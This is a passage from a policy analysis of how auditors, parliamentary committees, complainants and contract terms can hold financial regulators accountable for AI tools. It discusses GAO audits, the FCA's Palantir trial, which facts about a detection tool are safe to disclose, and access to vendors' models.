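Auditors can look at files that the public cannot. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined AI in financial services, including its use by regulators. It found that regulators were increasingly using AI for tasks such as identifying risks to financial institutions and detecting insider trading. It also found that the agency that supervises credit unions lacked some of the tools it needed to oversee AI.

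In an earlier audit, GAO checked the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies against federal requirements. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies and told 15 of them to correct or complete their inventories. This is good evidence that an auditor can find faults in official disclosures that an ordinary reader would miss, and a reason to be cautious about relying on unaudited inventories.

An auditor has to test a supervisory tool to find out whether it works. The auditor could repeat the regulator's own checks, such as the annex test and the random examinations of unflagged firms, with questionnaires and examiners it chose itself. This would be expensive, but it would not depend on anyone complaining, so auditors are one of the few outside bodies that could find errors in a firm's favour. The ECB's memorandum with the European Court of Auditors already gives the auditors a way to access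 supervisory files.

Parliamentary committees have less access but can question the people in charge. In March 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA about a trial of software from Palantir, a US data analysis company. The trial tested whether searching the FCA's data with the software could help fight financial crime, and the contract was worth £375,000, according to The Stack. The transcript, which the committee published as *Work of the Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), shows both what such questioning can achieve and its limits.

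Yuan Yang, a Labour member, asked which data Palantir could see. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, first said that the company had no access to the infrastructure holding the records. When Yang pressed for details, Rusu said Palantir would have access to "all the information that we use to identify financial crime". She then said that its software would process the data but the company would not see the underlying intelligence. The FCA's position, which took four questions to establish, seems to be that Palantir's product handles the records but its staff cannot read them.

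Yang then asked what independent oversight there was of Palantir's use of the data. Rusu pointed to the FCA's control of the system and to the terms of the contract. He confirmed that the FCA did the auditing in-house, through its supplier management teams. Another member asked whether the FCA could be certain that Palantir would keep none of the data. Rathi replied that keeping data would break the contract and the law, but that no major public body could give 100% certainty about every supplier.

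The committee thus established in public that the FCA, not an independent auditor, checked how the supplier used the data. Rusu held the post responsible for data and technology on the FCA's published list, so the members were questioning the right person. They asked about data security, procurement and Palantir's growing role in government, but not about how often the software linked an innocent person to a fraud network or who would answer for it. Committee members may find it easier to ask about a controversial company than about an error rate, especially if no auditor has given them one.

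The FCA described the trial as a proof of concept rather than an operational AI system. That label would matter less in Canada, where the directive covers pilots whose output contributes to decisions about real clients. A US agency might have been able to exempt the same trial.

### Who can complain

The person or firm that a decision harms has the clearest way to challenge it. A rejected candidate for a bank's board can use the review panel and the courts, and both the Canadian and the US rules require agencies to offer some way to challenge a decision made with AI. The Canadian directive extends this to businesses, while the US memo requires human review and appeal only for individuals. Under the US memo, a small payment company that AI rated poorly would need to rely on whatever appeal its regulator already offered.

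It is much harder to complain that a regulator failed to examine a firm. Vought's memo lists a system that "silently declines to take an action" among the ways AI can create risk. But the memo's appeal procedure depends on people knowing that an AI-enabled decision affected them.

The UK has a scheme for complaints against its financial regulators, including complaints that they failed to act. If the complainant is unhappy with the regulator's answer, an independent commissioner can investigate and recommend a remedy but cannot impose one. An investor in a failed firm could use the scheme without knowing anything about AI, and the commissioner could then ask how the regulator had ranked the firm, but only after the investor had lost money.

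Complaints about firms could reveal the problem earlier. Customers of UK financial firms can take disputes to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides whether the firm treated them fairly. Sarah Pritchard, the FCA's deputy chief executive, told the Treasury Committee about a proposal for the ombudsman and the FCA to report jointly and regularly on what they were seeing. The FCA could also compare the ombudsman's cases with its own AI rankings. Suppose 30 of the 900 firms that a tool passed over account for half of all the complaints upheld against those firms. Supervisors could look at those 30 first, although the complaints wouldn't prove the tool had missed serious problems, since large firms attract more complaints. The comparison would work poorly for banks like SVB, whose depositors had little to complain about until the week it failed.

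### What disclosure gives away

Regulators have good reasons to keep some of this secret. Suppose a tool raised an alert only when a trader made more than £50,000 shortly before a company announcement. If the regulator published the threshold, a trader with inside information could stop at £49,000. Supervisory files also contain banks' commercial secrets and personal details about candidates and customers. News that a supervisor is worried about a bank can also start a run.

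Publishing accurate test results can help people evade a tool. If the ECB announced that Heimdall tended to miss disclosures in annexes, a candidate with something damaging to disclose could put it in an annex.

But not every fact about a tool helps evaders, and a regulator could treat different kinds of information differently:

| Information | Use to someone trying to evade the tool | Possible treatment |
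|---|---|---|
| The tool's existence, purpose and owner | Very little | Publish before use |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Little, if the types of error stay secret | Publish every year |
| A specific weakness, such as missed annexes | A lot, until staff correct it | Tell the auditor at once and the public later |
| Thresholds and weights | A lot, while they are in use | Show only to auditors and courts |
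| Firms' files | Little, but disclosure could harm the firms | Show only to auditors and courts |

Existing practice suggests the first of these is feasible. Canada's border agency lists Fuzzy Search publicly even though it flags high-risk travellers. The Canadian guide suggests that departments with national security systems comply with as much of the directive as they can. It also notes that some could publish an impact assessment without revealing sensitive information. If a security agency can sometimes do this, a bank supervisor probably can too.

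Delayed publication suits weaknesses that staff can correct, but it needs a deadline. If a regulator may wait until it has fixed a fault, it can avoid embarrassment by putting off the repair. A limit of, say, twelve months would give it a reason to act sooner. After a major failure, as with SVB, there is less left to protect, so the regulator can release confidential material earlier.

The best way to scrutinize thresholds and files is a closed audit, in which the auditor sees everything but publishes only its conclusions. The public then has to trust the auditor, who may lack the skill to test a language model or may grow too close to the regulator. If the auditor also published how many faults it found and how many the regulator has corrected, outsiders would have some evidence about both.

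The random examinations that help regulators estimate a tool's misses would also make evasion less rewarding. If staff examine one in ten unflagged firms at random, a firm that has learned to get a low score still has a 10% chance of being examined. The regulator could announce this policy, because knowing about it does not help a firm avoid selection.

The secrecy objection is therefore strong for the details of live detection tools, but weak for most of what an outsider would need to know to ask who is responsible. It is weakest for summarising tools and rule-book chatbots, which have no alert threshold to game.

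### Access to suppliers' systems

An auditor with full legal access to a regulator may still be unable to examine an AI tool, because the regulator can't inspect it either. Szczepanik explains that the SEC uses commercial software for many of its AI products and that contractors typically own the intellectual property, so the SEC may not have access to the code or the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output).

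The US memo suggests that an agency test such a product before deployment, either by sending it queries and studying the answers or by giving test data to the supplier and receiving the results. The first method is much better for accountability, because a supplier that runs the test knows which cases are in it and has an interest in a good score.

The Canadian directive goes further for proprietary software, requiring the department to obtain and keep every released version of the components it uses. The government must also keep the right to test them for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside reviewers. With these terms, an auditor could rerun a disputed case on the version in use at the time. The requirement to keep every version is hard to meet for a large language model that runs on the supplier's computers, because few suppliers will hand over a copy of their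 main product. A realistic substitute would be guaranteed access to old versions for at least as long as people can challenge decisions based on them.

Whether a regulator can get such terms depends on its bargaining power. Outside suppliers had developed about 156 of the systems in the Canadian register, including 46 by Microsoft. *Fault Lines* reports that Microsoft has won UK public-sector contracts worth more than £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the second-largest supplier. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors". A small regulator that asked for special audit rights would probably get the standard contract. Governments could negotiate these rights once, on behalf of all public bodies, as Canada's directive in effect tries to do.

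Contract terms that protect confidential data can also conflict with terms that help auditors. Rusu told the Treasury Committee that the FCA would get confirmation at the end of the Palantir trial that all the data had been destroyed. This is a sensible protection against misuse by the supplier. But if the FCA opened an investigation because the software had linked two people, and one of them later asked why, an auditor would need the records and the output from that day. The FCA would have to save its own copies of both before the supplier deleted them.
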